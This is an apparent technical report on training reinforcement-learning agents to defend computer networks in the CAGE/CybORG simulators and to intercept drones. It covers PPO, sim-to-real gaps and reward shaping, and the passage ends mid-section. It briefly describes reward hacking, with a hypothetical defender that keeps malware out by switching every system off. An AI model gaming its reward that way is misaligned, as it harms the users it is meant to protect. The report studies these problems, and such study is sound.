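# Reinforcement learning for autonomous defensive systems: reward design, simulation-to-reality gaps and safety constraints

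## What is a defensive reinforcement-learning agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to earn higher rewards, without being shown the correct answers. Programs trained this way have beaten expert humans at Atari games, chess and Go. A defensive reinforcement-learning agent is a program trained this way to protect something against an attacker. This report covers agents that contain an intruder inside a computer network by sending commands to machines, and agents that intercept a hostile drone by steering an aircraft.

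### Reward, return and policy

The agent is the learning system. At each step it receives an observation from its sensors or logs, picks an action, and then receives a reward, which is a single number, and the next observation. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, usually a neural network whose weights change during training. Everything outside the agent is its environment. In network defence, that includes the machines, their users and the attacker (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026, *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*).

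One run from a starting point to an end is an episode. It may stop after a fixed number of steps or when something decisive happens, such as a collision. The agent tries to maximise the return, the sum of the rewards over the episode, and designers usually make later rewards count for less by multiplying them by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Suppose a network defender receives 0 for each step in which every machine is clean and −1 for each step in which an intruder controls one. The episode lasts three steps, and the intruder gets in at the second and stays. With a discount factor of 0.9, the return is 0 + 0.9 × (−1) + 0.81 × (−1) = −1.71. If the defender had kept the intruder out for one more step, the return would have been −0.81, so training favours actions that cause that delay. At this discount factor, a loss twenty steps ahead counts about 12% as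 much as the same loss now, and a loss after the episode ends doesn't count. This is a problem for a defender facing the patient intruders Hicks and colleagues mention, who may enter a network months or years before they do any damage.

The underlying mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the present state contains everything useful for predicting the next one. Real defenders almost never see the full state. They see an alert, which may be false, or a camera image, which shows a drone's direction but doesn't directly give its distance. Researchers therefore use the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which adds a set of possible observations and a model of how the hidden state produces them.

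When an agent can observe only part of the state, the history matters again. In the formal version set out in *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025), the agent maintains a belief, meaning a probability for each state it might be in, and updates it from past actions and observations. In practice, agents often use a short list of features computed from the raw sensor data instead of a belief. An agent with no memory can fail in basic ways. *Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023), a joint report by the Alan Turing Institute in London and CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes attacking agents in a Microsoft study that could find a password at one step but could not remember it at the next.

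*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method for improving a policy. The algorithm runs the current policy and records what happens. For each recorded action, it estimates the advantage, which is how much better or worse things went than the agent forecast for that situation. It then adjusts the network to make actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely, collects new experience with the updated policy, and repeats. Large adjustments are risky because the recorded data come from the old policy and become less reliable for training as the new policy diverges from it. PPO limits this risk by clipping the training objective. Suppose the old policy isolated a suspicious laptop 10% of the time, the result was better than forecast, and the clipping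 range is 20%. Raising the probability to 12% improves the objective, but raising it further doesn't improve it any more for that piece of experience.

Clipping removes the incentive for a large change to the policy without forbidding one. Schulman and colleagues tested it on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with no limit on the updates. The second average was negative because the policy trained without a limit ended up far worse than random on one task.

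Hicks and colleagues, who drew on a workshop of 25 specialists from universities, industry and government, argue that the main obstacle in network defence is turning the real problem into states, observations, actions and rewards, so better algorithms are probably not what defensive agents need most.

### An intruder and a drone

Someone in the accounts department opens an attachment that gives an intruder control of one laptop. The intruder probes the office network, finds a saved password and logs in to a file server, looking for a way to the customer database. The defender sees only parts of this, such as a burst of connection attempts and then a login at an odd hour. It can scan a machine for malware, cut it off from the network or restore it from a clean copy, but each action has a drawback, since the people in accounts cannot work on a machine that is offline.

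Security teams now handle such cases with playbooks, which are written procedures for each kind of alert, and with analysts who decide which procedure fits. Machine learning mostly helps earlier, with detection. Lohn and colleagues found that most work on AI in cyber defence had gone into detecting intrusions, leaving people to choose the response, and that no organisation had put an autonomous cyber defence system into operation as of June 2023. They use HermeticWiper to show how this arrangement can delay the response. Russia released the program, which left computers unable to start, into Ukrainian networks on the eve of the 2022 invasion. Engineers analysed it and published its signature within hours, but it was still disabling machines a month later. A reinforcement-learning agent would take over this slower step by choosing and carrying out the response.

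AP's *Jet-powered drones outpace Ukrainian defenses as manufacturers race to build new interceptors*, from October 2026, describes a second scene, in which an air-defence crew outside Kyiv watches a red marker cross a tablet at night. Moments later the drone passes over, already out of range of their machine guns. Ukraine has had much more success using small interceptor aircraft against slower drones. Moskalenko (2026), in *Russia's faster Shaheds could rival ballistic missiles this winter*, explains that a radar team spots the target and a crew launches an interceptor towards it. The operator then has to find the drone through the onboard camera, approach from behind, and ram it or detonate close by. Cloud, fog and rain make the search harder, because radar can guide the interceptor to the right area but cannot do the final targeting.

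In interception, a reinforcement-learning agent would replace the human pilot in the last part of the chase, and also the classical guidance rules that engineers might otherwise use. The simplest rule, pure pursuit, always steers the interceptor at the target's present position. Proportional navigation turns the interceptor in proportion to how fast the direction to the target is rotating, which leads it towards a meeting point instead of into a tail chase. According to *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026), both rules need an unbroken line of sight and cope poorly with manoeuvring targets, so people still fly most interceptors by hand in that final stage.

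In both cases, people turn to automation for speed. CrowdStrike (2026), a security company, defines breakout time as the time between an intruder's first access and their move to another system. For criminal intruders in 2025, it put the average at 29 minutes and the fastest it observed at 27 seconds. An attentive analyst may be able to respond within 29 minutes, but nobody can read an alert, consult a playbook and isolate a laptop in 27 seconds. In Ukraine, faster drones have cut the time that mobile teams have to react and shoot at them from about a minute to as little as six seconds, according to Katola (2026), in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills*.

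Speed is not always a good reason to use an autonomous agent. Some attacks unfold slowly enough for people to handle, and Lohn and colleagues advise against using autonomy for those. Quick decisions also don't help an interceptor that is too slow to catch its target. Defense News' *Ukraine races to field faster interceptors as Russia hammers its energy grid* (2026) reports drones flying at up to 600 km/h, well above the top speed of the average Ukrainian interceptor. Reuters' *Ukraine races to counter Russia's jet-powered drone attacks* reports that many new, faster interceptors proved hard to control in trials in July 2026, at speeds that sometimes exceeded 400 km/h, and that some crashed into fields and forests.

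A defensive system can also be fast without learning, since a script can execute a playbook in milliseconds. In 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, staged a contest in which computers attacked and defended one another with no human involvement. According to the CSET report, the entrants used almost no machine learning and relied on techniques that people had mostly prescribed. The case for reinforcement learning is that nobody can write a good rule for every situation. Ten computers, each running ten programs with ten security settings, offer a thousand possible actions, about three times the number of legal moves on an empty Go board. An agent that learns from its own experience may also find responses that its designers did not think of, which is useful against attackers who exploit what designers overlooked.

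### Why training happens in simulation

A defensive agent learns by trial and error, so early in training a network defender will disconnect healthy servers and ignore real intrusions, and an interceptor will fly into the ground. Training also takes a great many trials. Schulman and colleagues used a million steps for each of their robot tasks, which they had chosen because they required little computation. On a live network, at one action a minute, a million steps would take almost two years. In the CSET report's timing, CybORG, the simulated network used in a series of public competitions called CAGE, took about three milliseconds a step, so simulating the network for a million steps would take less than an hour, excluding the agent's own computation. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, robot simulators running on graphics processors can handle thousands of robots at once.

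A simulation computes an abstract model. In a simulated network, a laptop may be just a few numbers, one of which records whether the attacker controls it, and "restore" resets that number. In a simulated flight, equations of motion give the aircraft's next position. An emulation runs real software on virtual machines, so an attack is a real program exploiting a real operating system, and restoring a machine takes a realistic amount of time. Emulation is closer to the conditions of use but much slower. Hicks and colleagues warn that an agent trained in simulation can learn from artefacts, quirks that exist only in the simulator, and then perform very well there but unpredictably elsewhere. Emulation is not fully realistic either, since somebody still has to imitate the office staff and the intruder.

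The sim-to-real gap is the loss of performance when a policy trained in simulation is used outside it. Authors vary in their usage, and Hicks and colleagues apply the phrase to the mismatch between the simulator and the real system. Aljalbout and colleagues keep the two ideas apart. They call the difference between the environments the reality gap and the difference in results the performance gap, which for a policy π is

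performance gap = |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|

where J is the return that the policy earns on average in each place. The distinction is useful because the two need not move together. No simulator matches reality exactly, and a policy that tolerates the mismatch can still transfer well. A small mismatch can also be ruinous if the policy has come to depend on it. Batteries are one of their examples: voltage sags when motors draw hard, simulators rarely model this, and a policy that learned to fly at the limit of its simulated motors will ask the real ones for force they cannot deliver.

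### What makes the problem hard

The designers have to express what they want as a number. The CSET report describes a hypothetical agent whose only goal is to keep malware off every system, and which does so by switching every system off. This is reward hacking, which means earning high reward in a way the designers did not intend. A more careful reward would also count the work that users get done, but then someone must decide how many minutes of a blocked payroll server are as bad as one infected laptop. The agent will act on that ratio even if they chose it without much thought.

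The agent also trains in an environment that differs from the one where it will work, and the differences go beyond physics and software. Hicks and colleagues warn that if the simulated network has no ordinary users, the defender may learn to stop attacks in ways that badly disrupt legitimate traffic, because the disruption affected no one during training.

A defensive agent also needs limits on what it may do. The training described above improves the average return, which can be high even if the agent occasionally causes a disaster. A policy that stops more intrusions than any analyst but takes a hospital's records offline once in a thousand episodes may still score best. Engineers can write limits into the training problem or check each action before it takes effect. Lohn and colleagues also say that human operators must be able to redirect a system or shut it down for it to be trustworthy.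 But defense is automated because people have too little time to intervene, so at least some of the limits have to work without them.

Most robots face these three difficulties in some form, but a defensive agent also faces an opponent who wants it to fail and can study its habits. In a network, an attacker may plant false observations to mislead the defender. According to the CSET report, an agent running on the machines it protects would probably also be easy for an adversary to steal and take apart. Most network simulators nevertheless train the defender against attackers with a fixed strategy, which makes the opponent a predictable part of the environment.

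The air war over Ukraine shows how quickly that assumption can go out of date. Defense News reports that interceptors downed more than 70% of the Shahed drones, a slow propeller-driven type, that were brought down over Kyiv in February 2026. Russia responded with faster drones. According to Ukrainian military data seen by Reuters, it launched around 450 drones travelling at 240 to 500 km/h in June and around 2,850 in August. An interception policy trained on February's drones would have faced faster targets by the end of the summer, even if it had transferred well from simulation to real flight.

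## How is an agent trained to defend a computer network?

Researchers mostly train and compare network defenders in CybORG, the simulator used in the CAGE competitions. Four of these competitions have been run by The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP), a defence research partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. Teams submit a defender, and the organisers score every entry against the same scripted attackers. CAGE Challenge 2, from 2022, is small enough to follow move by move.

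### What the defender sees and does

The network belongs to a factory and has 13 hosts (machines). Five are office computers in a user subnet. An enterprise subnet holds three servers and the defender's machine. An operational subnet holds three hosts and the operational server, which keeps the factory running. Firewalls separate the subnets, so an attacker who starts on an office computer must go through the enterprise subnet to reach the operational server.

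At each step the defender receives 52 bits, four for each host. *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (Foley, Wang and colleagues, 2022) explains that two of the four bits record activity on the host (nothing, a scan or an exploit) and the other two record the attacker's access (none, user or administrator). The bits show only what the defender has detected. For example, when an exploit fails, the defender can't tell exactly which exploit the attacker tried, although knowing this would help it choose where to set a trap.

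The defender then picks one of 145 actions. Sleep does nothing, and Monitor looks over the whole network. The other 143 each apply one of eleven commands to one of the 13 hosts. Analyse examines a host closely, Remove kills malicious processes, and Restore returns the host to a clean state. The remaining eight commands set up decoys, fake services that waste an attacker's time. The policy is a neural network that takes 52 inputs and outputs a probability for each of the 145 actions. The defender's score starts at zero and can only fall. The defender loses points for hosts the attacker controls, for each use of Restore and, most heavily, for disruption of the operational server.

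### One attack and one defence

Every episode begins with the attacker in full control of one office computer, which the defender cannot clean. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023), the organisers' account of the challenge, describes three attackers. B-line knows the layout of the network and takes the shortest route to the operational server. Meander does not know the layout and tries to take over every host in one subnet before moving to the next. Sleep never attacks, which tests whether the defender leaves a healthy network alone.

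B-line starts an attack by searching the subnet for other hosts. On its second turn it scans one of them to learn which services are running, and on its third it exploits a weakness in one of those services. This usually gives it ordinary user access, and occasionally administrator access. On its fourth turn it escalates to administrator access, which always works if the defender hasn't removed B-line by then. It repeats the process on an enterprise server and then in the operational subnet, and once it controls the operational server it disrupts the factory on every turn.

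The defender can set up a decoy on the scanned host in one step, and the attacker usually needs at least two to discover that the service is fake. If the exploit succeeds anyway, the defender can use Remove, but only while the attacker has ordinary user access, and the attacker can escalate on its next turn. After that only Restore works, and using it loses the defender points. A defender will therefore score badly if it restores hosts at the first suspicious sign, even if no attack gets far, but if it waits for certainty it will often be too late to use Remove.

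### Training, and who won

The defender learns this timing by playing the game thousands of times. *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026) uses PPO to train one neural network to choose actions and another to forecast the return, each with two hidden layers of 256 units. Training lasts 500,000 steps, or 2,500 games of 200 steps each. The defender's early moves are close to random, but when it happens to use Remove just after an exploit and saves points, PPO makes Remove more likely the next time a similar pattern of bits appears.

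A policy trained against one of the two attackers, B-line or Meander, does poorly against the other, and a policy trained against both does worse against each than a specialist does. According to *Beyond CAGE* (2022), the team that won the first CAGE challenge avoided this problem with a hierarchy. It trained one PPO policy against B-line, another against Meander, and a third only to choose which of the two should act. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the team's own account, reports average scores of −8.09 against B-line and −4.58 against Meander over 100 steps. Each step of disruption on the operational server deducts 10 points, so the attackers almost never got that far.

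A hierarchy also did best in CAGE 2. Teams submitted eighteen agents, and Kiely and colleagues published a confidence interval for each attacker and game length (30, 50 and 100 steps). Adding up the midpoints gives about −55 for the top entry, a hierarchy of PPO policies with some hand-written rules. The runner-up, at about −57, combined many separately trained PPO policies by vote. The best entry that used a single PPO policy alone scored about −74, and the lowest in the published table scored about −146. An entry based on tree search, which looks ahead through possible moves, did worst of all and was so slow that the organisers could run only two games in each setting.

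The winning entry mostly analysed hosts and removed the intruder before it could escalate, while the next two relied on decoys. Average scores don't show such differences, so Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025) analysed two of the entries by tracking infiltrations and clean-ups instead.

The hierarchies were also closely fitted to the competition. Foley and colleagues replaced the learned selector with a single rule that classifies the attacker as Meander if it scans two different hosts in the first four steps, and otherwise as B-line or no attacker. This works because B-line and Meander always open differently. The selector would still have to choose one of its two specialists against a third kind of attacker, which neither had trained against.

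### Five defenders and a network with users

CAGE Challenge 4, from 2024, resembles a working organisation more closely. Its network has a headquarters, two deployed networks that carry out missions, and an undefended contractor's network where the attacker starts. Four defenders look after one subnet each, and a fifth looks after three subnets at headquarters. Each defender sees only its own part of the network and can broadcast eight bits to the others at every step. For every episode, the simulator randomly gives each subnet one to six servers and three to ten user hosts, according to *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025).

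User agents now simulate the staff. They work on their own machines, connect to services, set off false alarms and sometimes fall for a phishing message that lets the attacker in. The defenders lose points when the staff can't work, so blocking traffic to a subnet may lose them more points than the intrusion would have. An episode lasts 500 steps and has three phases. The parts of the network that matter most and the zones that may communicate change from phase to phase.

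Actions also take time in CAGE 4. Analyse and the decoy command take two steps, Remove three and Restore five. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, found that if a defender issues a command while still busy, the simulator discards it without an error message but still deducts a point if it was Restore. KEEP, the graph-based agent from the 2025 paper on generalisable agents, checks whether it is busy before acting. When Rice and colleagues switched that check off, KEEP's average score fell from −187 to −287, almost entirely because of penalties for Restores that never happened.

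The top four of the 14 entries in this challenge used hand-written rules. KEEP, which did not, came fifth. *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (2026) lists what the rules encoded: which actions were valid, which alerts to ignore, which traffic to allow in each phase, and when Restore or Remove was worth using. Agents trained on reward alone did not learn these things reliably. The simulator shows an alert only at the step when it occurs, so the winning team also gave its defenders a simple memory, a flag that stayed on the host until they had cleaned it.

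Rice and colleagues collected the scores that learned defenders have achieved since then.

| Defender | Method | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | All defenders sleep | −6,592.68 |
| KEEP | PPO on a graph of the network | −193.68 |
| ACDZero | Tree search guided by a graph network | −150.03 |
| HC-MARL | Hierarchy with seven defenders | −131.6 |
| H-MARL Expert | Learned specialists, chosen by an expert's rule | −129.53 |
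| Challenge runner-up | Hand-written rules | −118.46 |
| Challenge winner | Hand-written rules | −113.81 |

Learned defenders have closed most of the gap to the winner, but none in this collection has passed it. The best of them, H-MARL, still depends on human knowledge, since a version that learned to choose between its specialists did worse, scoring −181.62. In *ACDZero*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) returned to tree search, which had failed in CAGE 2, and made it practical by using a trained graph network to guide it towards promising actions.

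Small differences in the table mean little, because an average over 100 episodes of KEEP has a standard error of about 6 points, more than the gap between the winner and the runner-up. HC-MARL used seven defenders where the challenge provides five, so its task was somewhat different. The gap between KEEP and H-MARL Expert is large enough to show a real difference, but most of it comes from the one-point penalty for using Restore. In paired tests by Rice and colleagues, the two were 50.9 points apart, and KEEP's more frequent use of Restore accounted for 40.3 of those points.

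Other researchers also cannot build on the winning rules, because none of the four teams ranked above KEEP released its code. Researchers therefore compare new work with KEEP and H-MARL Expert, the best publicly available defenders.

### When the network changes size

Companies add and remove computers all the time, but an ordinary policy works only for a fixed set of them. If the factory in CAGE 2 added a fourteenth computer, the observation would grow from 52 bits to 56 and the list of actions from 145 to 156. The trained neural network would have no weights for the new inputs and outputs, so the team would have to build a larger one and train it again. Each input is also tied to a particular computer, so what the policy learns about defending one office computer does not carry over to the one beside it.

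A graph neural network avoids this by treating the computer network as a set of connected nodes. It applies the same calculation to every host, combining the host's features with those of the nodes it connects to, so the number of weights is the same for ten hosts as for a thousand.

Dudman and Bull (2025), in *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks*, added such a network to a standard PPO agent and called the result TERLA. The agent converts each observation into a graph, passes it through two graph layers and adds up the results for all the hosts. This produces a summary of 70 numbers, however large the network is. An ordinary PPO policy then reads the summary and picks one of five actions:

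- do nothing
- check the least compromised host for malware
- remove the intruder from the most compromised host
- restore the most compromised host
- place a decoy on the most compromised host

The summary no longer identifies individual machines, so the policy selects only an action, and a fixed rule applies it to the host ranked as most compromised. Hosts with alerts for both a malicious process and a malicious connection rank highest, followed by hosts with only a process alert and then hosts with only a connection alert. If several hosts tie, the rule selects the first.

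Dudman and Bull made two further changes to help the defenders learn. They stopped sending observations to a defender while it was busy, so that it wouldn't learn from commands the simulator had discarded. They also gave each defender a training reward based on its own part of the network, because CAGE 4 gives all five defenders the same reward, regardless of whose actions earned it. They went back to the official reward for the final evaluation, which ran for 100 episodes.

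Ordinary PPO defenders scored −2,825 on average and five separately trained TERLA defenders scored −2,773, a difference well within the noise. But the TERLA defenders acted only 6% to 7% of the time, compared with about a third for PPO. Dudman and Bull then trained a single TERLA policy on all the segments and used a copy of it in each. This scored −2,048, probably because the policy could learn from the whole network. Ordinary PPO defenders can't share a policy because their inputs differ in size. PPO with the two training changes but without the graph and the five actions scored −6,300, barely better than no defence.

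These results show that one policy can defend segments of different sizes, although it had trained on the same kinds of segment. *An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence* (2025) went further with a related design, moving trained agents to networks with users added or removed. The transferred agents performed about as well as agents trained on those networks, but their results varied more as the layouts became less familiar.

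TERLA still scores poorly by the standards of CAGE 4. KEEP, which also uses a graph and handles networks of any size, loses less than a tenth as many points. Longer training explains little of this difference. Dudman and Bull trained TERLA for about 2,000 episodes, and when Rice and colleagues retrained KEEP from scratch, four runs averaged −458 after the same number. TERLA's design may be limiting its performance. KEEP evaluates actions on particular hosts and connections, whereas TERLA chooses hosts using a rule based only on current alerts and cannot block traffic.

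### Language models as defenders

A language model reads text, so its inputs aren't fixed, and it already has some knowledge of security. In *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested whether that knowledge could replace training. They turned each CAGE 4 observation into a short written report, told the model it was a cybersecurity expert defending a network, and asked for an action and a reason. For comparison, they retrained KEEP and ran both kinds of team against several attackers.

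Five defenders using GPT-4o-mini scored −2,547 on average, and five using KEEP scored −493. The language models were also about 104 times slower, taking 4,705 seconds per run compared with 45 for KEEP, excluding KEEP's training time. Each run had two episodes of 500 steps, so the language-model team took about 4.7 seconds per step. That delay might be tolerable on a real network, even against a 27-second breakout, but it is a serious obstacle in training because a million steps would take 54 days. Cost is another obstacle, since five defenders need 2,500 model calls per episode.

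The models' written reasons revealed some of their mistakes. They misidentified which defender had sent a warning, and one model interpreted Remove as disconnecting the host until the prompt defined the action. The models also avoided Restore, possibly because the prompt had stressed how much it disrupts users.

The comparison put the language models at an unnecessary disadvantage, however. The prompt didn't mention the reward that KEEP had trained on, and it left out the Sleep action to keep the models active. Rice and colleagues point to the effect of leaving out Sleep in one episode that Castro and colleagues analysed. In about a fifth of its decisions, the model had the information that its decoy was still in progress but ordered an Analyse anyway, and the simulator discards such orders. Castro and colleagues also ran only two episodes per experiment, with small models from early 2025.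 Their results are weak evidence about today's much stronger models, though calling a model at every step is still expensive.

Giving the language model fewer decisions can reduce those costs. Castro and colleagues tried a team of one language-model defender and four KEEP defenders, and found that the model with the best score, o3-mini, was also the slowest. *Enhancing Cloud Network Resilience via a Robust LLM-Empowered Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework* (2026) uses a language model to set overall tactics and small reinforcement-learning agents, each of which sees only its own region, to choose individual actions. The system needs no retraining when the network grows, because the language model reads a written description and the agents' local views keep the same form. Its scores cannot be compared with those from CAGE because it runs in a different simulator, Yawning Titan.

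Other researchers use the language model only before or during training, so the finished defender is as fast as any other neural network. *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025) uses a model to design the reward before training, and some of the resulting defenders delayed the attacker's disruption for longer. In *Ask the Expert* (2026), Martinez, Satyam and colleagues consult the model during training. Their method collects moments when the attacker has just reached a new host and occasionally sends up to twenty of them to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which recommends an action for each host. If the PPO agent chose a recommended action at such a moment, it receives a bonus of at most 0.01 on top of its normal reward. At the published settings, a run of 300,000 steps needs only about a dozen calls to the model.

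In CAGE 2 this made learning faster. After 100,000 steps the tutored agent scored −61.3 against B-line, where plain PPO scored −89.7, and −98.8 against Meander, where PPO scored −139.9. By 300,000 steps its lead had shrunk, with −17.9 to PPO's −21.5 against B-line and −28.6 to −30.4 against Meander. The language model alone doesn't account for these gains, because Martinez and colleagues adapted the prompt to each attacker's habits, and the method automatically gives the full bonus for Restore when the model's latest answer leaves out a newly compromised host. The top entry of 2022 scored higher than the tutored agent over games of the same length, at about −14 against B-line and −17 against Meander.

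## What should a network defender be rewarded for?

A defender in CybORG learns from penalties that the simulator's designers set by hand, and the CAGE 2 organisers ranked the entries by the same penalties. Foley and colleagues list them:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| The attacker has administrator access to a user host | −0.1 per step |
| The attacker has administrator access to a server | −1 per step |
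| The attacker disrupts the operational server | −10 per step |
| The defender restores a machine | −1 each time |

Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks explain in *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* (2023) that the penalty for the Restore action represents the disruption to the machine's users.

This is a dense reward, which scores many states and actions at every step. A sparse reward scores only a few outcomes, such as whether the factory is still running. Most network simulators use dense rewards because frequent feedback speeds up learning. But a dense reward also requires the designer to decide how much very different things count relative to each other. In CybORG, the penalty for one Restore equals the penalty for ten steps of an infected laptop, and the penalty for one step of disruption equals that for ten Restores.

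### Which machines are worth saving

Suppose the attacker controls a user host and the defender is deciding whether to restore it. If the defender never does, it loses 0.1 at every step, and with a discount factor γ the total loss is

0.1 + 0.1γ + 0.1γ² + … = 0.1/(1 − γ)

Restoring the host carries a penalty of 1, so it improves the defender's score only if this total is more than 1, which requires γ to exceed 0.9. At 0.99, the value Bates and colleagues used in 2023, the total is 10 and the defender should restore the host. At 0.8, the total is 0.5 and the defender scores better by abandoning it. With no discounting, restoring the host improves the score only if more than ten steps remain. The shortest CAGE 2 games lasted 30 steps, so by this calculation, restoring a user host compromised in the last third of those games would not improve the score.

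The calculation assumes that the host stays clean, but the attacker can retake it from its permanent foothold with one successful exploit and one escalation. If the attacker regains control after three steps, Restore avoids 0.3 points in penalties but incurs a penalty of 1. On a server, the same Restore would avoid 3 points. The penalties therefore favour a defender that keeps restoring servers but stops restoring laptops.

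However, the attacker needs those laptops to reach the operational server. At γ = 0.99, one step of disruption twenty steps from now counts as a loss of 8.2 points, so a Restore is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of that disruption by more than about 12 percentage points. At γ = 0.9, it would have to lower the chance by 82 percentage points. A defender can learn the long-term value of a clean laptop, but it receives the penalty for Restore immediately and the evidence of the benefit many moves later, mixed up with the effects of everything else it did.

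Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, find other cases where the same reward questionably treats hosts as equivalent. All user hosts carry the same penalty, although some are easier to attack than others. The operational server carries the same penalty as an enterprise server, even though an attacker who controls the operational server can disrupt the factory on the next move. The three operational hosts carry a penalty as low as a laptop's, although they share a subnet with the operational server.

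The default reward in Yawning Titan, a simpler simulator that treats the network as a graph of connected machines, is stranger. It deducts 10 points for isolating a machine and 8 for adding a deceptive one, but gives 0.5 for doing nothing. There is no penalty for compromised machines until the attacker holds more than 30% of the network. On these terms alone, an idle defender of 50 machines gains half a point per step while the attacker takes the first 15. The full function has further terms, but Bates and colleagues found no clear justification for the sizes of the rewards and penalties.

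Better numbers might seem to be the answer. In 2023 Bates and colleagues took the winning design from CAGE 2 and trained it 15 times with each of several sets of penalties. They scored every defender on the original penalties, over games of 100 steps:

| Penalties used in training | Against B-line | Against Meander |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −15.99 | −17.00 |
| All ten times larger | −16.13 | −17.24 |
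| All ten times smaller | −15.95 | −43.70 |
| Only the −1 and −10 penalties ten times larger | −15.68 | −42.21 |

Against B-line, the differences were not statistically significant. Against Meander, two of the changes made the defender do much worse. One, in the last row, made a laptop worth a hundredth of a server instead of a tenth, and Meander tries to take every host in a subnet. The other divided all the penalties by ten. This leaves the best policy unchanged, so the defender had the right objective but failed to learn that policy. Bates and colleagues suggest that such small penalties give too weak a signal. A designer therefore has to get the absolute size of the penalties right as well as the ratios between them.

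They also tried adding a positive reward of 0.1 or 1 to every step that would otherwise have scored zero. The smaller reward made no significant difference to the 100-step scores, and the larger one made the defender worse against Meander. Letting a language model propose the reward, as in *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense*, saves experts some work, but the reward still has to trade one kind of harm against another.

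### Hints that leave the goal unchanged

If the only goal is to keep the factory running, the penalties for laptops and servers give the defender early warning of trouble, long before the factory stops. Adding intermediate rewards or penalties like these is called reward shaping, and the agent may learn to optimize them instead of pursuing the goal. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the example of a robot footballer that earns a bonus for getting the ball. These bonuses can add up to more than the reward for scoring.

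Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that one kind of hint avoids this danger. The designer chooses a function Φ, known as a potential, which assigns a number to each state, usually higher for more promising states. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With this addition, the best policy for the original reward is still the best policy. The reason is that the extra rewards cancel. Over three steps, with the usual discounting, they add up to

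[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of the states in between cancel, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The agent cannot influence Φ(s₀), the potential of the starting state. The other remaining term shrinks towards zero as the task goes on, and in a task that ends, the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero. The extra rewards then change every policy's return by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the ranking of the policies stays the same.

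For example, suppose the potential is minus the number of compromised machines, with γ = 0.9. When the intruder compromises a machine, the defender receives 0.9 × (−1) − 0 = −0.9. When the defender cleans the machine on the next step, it receives 0 − (−1) = 1, which discounting reduces to 0.9, so the two rewards cancel. If the defender instead got a point for each clean-up and lost nothing for each infection, it could gain by repeatedly letting the intruder in and removing it.

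Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any other form of added reward can change the best policy in some environments. CybORG's penalties are not potential-based. A potential-based version would deduct about 0.1 points once, when a laptop was infected, and return them when the defender cleaned it. CybORG instead deducts 0.1 points at every step until the laptop is cleaned. This is reasonable if an infected laptop is harmful in itself, but the designers then have to justify 0.1 as a measure of that harm.

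A safe hint can still be useless, as Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. For a learner that keeps a table of values, shaping has the same effect as using the potential as the initial estimate of each state's value, so a poor potential gives it a poor start. Neural networks add complications that the theorem doesn't cover. Müller and Kudenko (2025) found that adding a constant to the whole potential can change how much the shaping helps, even though it doesn't change the best policy. The rule about final states also has the odd consequence that if an episode ends with three compromised machines, the defender in the example above must get three points back on the last step. Otherwise, it would have an extra incentive to clean the network just before the episode ended.

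Network defence is harder still because the potential depends on the true state, and the defender sees only alerts. The true state is available in the simulator, so designers could calculate the potential from it. The extra rewards would still cancel, because they add up along the path the network took, regardless of what the defender saw. But many of them would look random to the defender. If an exploit went undetected, the defender would lose a point at a step when none of its 52 bits had changed, and PPO would tend to make the action it had just taken less likely. Designers could instead calculate the potential from the alerts, but then the defender would lose points for false alarms and not for undetected intrusions.

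Eck, Soh and colleagues (2013), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs*, define the potential over the agent's beliefs instead of the true state. They tested this on a program that had to find good rocks on a grid and then leave. Because it planned only a few steps ahead, it tended to leave early for a guaranteed ten points. A potential that favoured being sure about the rocks before leaving greatly increased its total score. However, the program updated its beliefs using a complete model of its small world. In CAGE 2, three levels of access on 13 hosts allow about 1.6 million combinations, and on a real network nobody has a reliable model of how the intruder moves between them. Bates and colleagues consider it an open question whether anyone can construct a suitable potential for network defence.

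### Rewarding only the outcome

The alternative is to reward only the outcome, without hints. Bates and colleagues compared five rewards in Yawning Titan. The sparse-positive reward gives the defender 1 point for each step that ends with no compromised machines. The sparse-negative reward deducts 1 point when the attacker controls every machine, and the sparse-positive-negative reward does both. The simple dense reward deducts 1 point per compromised machine. The complex dense reward also deducts 0.5 for a Restore and 0.25 for a decoy.

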